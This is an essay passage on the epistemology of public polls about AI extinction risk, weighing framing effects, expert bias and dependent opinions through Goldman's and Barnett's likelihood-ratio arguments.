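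Sceptics who dismiss high public figures as fear are making the same argument. If frightening films or headlines would have produced a 15% median whether or not AI was dangerous, that median is not evidence about the risk. The same reasoning applies to reassuring results. When the graduates answered in odds, their median estimate of extinction risk fell to less than 1 in 10 million, and in another survey 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely". A sceptic who attributes the 15% to the percentage box can't treat the answers in odds as the public's considered judgement, since the list of rare events may have influenced them just as much.

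Anyone who treats a poll median of 2% as evidence against a high risk should be able to name a higher median that would count as evidence for it. Someone who accepts 2% as common sense but would have dismissed 20% as hysteria had made up her mind before the poll.

When the Forecasting Research Institute scored short-run forecasts by members of the public, the more accurate forecasters tended to give lower probabilities of extinction, which seems to favour the lower figures. But the pattern held for extinction risks in general, so it may only show that people who handle percentages well give smaller numbers for rare events. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, and the institute found no such link among the tournament's participants.

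### When the experts have an interest

Public opinion might deserve more weight where specialists have something to gain. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosopher's study of how laypeople can choose between experts who disagree, reports that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Goldman concludes that a layperson who finds clear evidence of bias in only one of two rival experts, and has nothing else to go on, should trust the other more.

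Unlike the public, people who work on AI can benefit from a high or low estimate of its risk. Engineers at AI companies have reason to play down a danger that might bring regulation, and organisations that work on AI safety depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Goldman also notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect.

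Being unbiased doesn't make the public well informed. Learning that a specialist is biased moves the likelihood ratio of her testimony towards 1, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio of the public's answer. Crowds guess quantities well when people err independently and in different directions, because their errors cancel. The habit of writing 1% or 2% for anything remote is an error that people share, so surveying more of them doesn't cancel it.

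Barnett's *Belief Dependence* uses an example about telling the sex of chickens to show that the number of people who agree may matter little. Dawn judges by a chicken's head movements, and millions of other people judge by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance, because the millions all rely on one method that is no more reliable than Dawn's. Similarly, if the graduates all produced their answers by the same habit, their hundreds of answers count as about one, and that habit has no known record of being right.

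### Whether the public adds anything to the experts

Public concern about AI could matter even if laypeople know little, provided that it reflects something beyond what specialists have told them. Goldman worked out the condition with likelihood ratios. Let H be the hypothesis that AI is dangerous, E the event that experts warn about it and F the event that the public is alarmed. The ratio for both events together is a product:

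[P(E if H) ÷ P(E if not H)] × [P(F if E and H) ÷ P(F if E and not H)]

Suppose experts would issue warnings with probability 0.6 if AI were dangerous and 0.3 if it weren't. The first bracket is then 2. If the public has a 0.4 chance of believing a warning whether it is true or false, the second bracket is 1 and the total is 2, so the public's alarm adds nothing, even though the public believes only some of the warnings it hears. If people believed true warnings with probability 0.5 and false ones with probability 0.4, the total would rise to 2.5. Goldman calls someone who follows another's opinion equally often whether it is true or false a "non-discriminating reflector".

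Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of counting heads. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that people often check a source's reliability before relying on it, in which case their agreement is some evidence that the source is trustworthy. In the formula, such checking can raise the second bracket above 1.

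The weight a public estimate deserves depends mainly on how much checking the public did. Barnett's own rule is that agreement which could have been predicted with certainty counts only once. After hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, some growth in public concern was predictable, though not its exact size, so the rise in the share of Britons who named AI adds little evidence beyond the statement itself. The Harvard audience's answers suggest that many people check lightly. Newcomers' estimates rose most after one evening with an advocate, and so did their confidence, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. A pollster therefore can't identify the well-considered answers by asking people how sure they are.

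The graduates of 2022 are a better case for independence, since they answered before the statement and before ChatGPT. They and the AI experts may have reached similar figures separately. But that independence helps only if the graduates would have answered differently had AI been harmless. They gave nuclear extinction the same 2%, which is a reason to doubt that they would have.

The experts' half of the formula is uncertain too. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament wondered whether asking experts for odds would change a 2% median to something like 1 in 50,000. If so, the first bracket is also closer to 1 than the experts' confidence suggests.

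### What the figure can support

Public estimates may matter for policy even if they are not evidence about AI. A government needs to know whether voters would accept strict rules for AI companies, and a poll is the obvious way to find out. The 70% agreement in July 2023 is useful evidence for this because it measures voters' opinions.

Karger compares tracking beliefs about extinction to tracking inflation expectations, which Federal Reserve researchers follow carefully. He told 80,000 Hours that surveys have collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and that a similar record for extinction risks would show how beliefs about the risks and possible policies change. But inflation forecasts can eventually be checked against the actual rate, while a record of extinction estimates would mostly show changes in opinion.

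The statistician Steven Stern draws a related distinction between calibration, whether probabilities are numerically correct, and discrimination, whether they put outcomes in the right order. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), he discusses Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century. Stern thinks a number used in public argument need not be well calibrated if it has "the right sort of psychological impact". One in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, and one in three might cause panic, so one in six suits a campaigner well. He still hopes that careless use of probability will die out. Campaigners can win attention for AI in the same way by quoting a survey median because it sounds serious, but lawmakers deciding how much to spend on the danger would need an estimate that reflects the actual risk.
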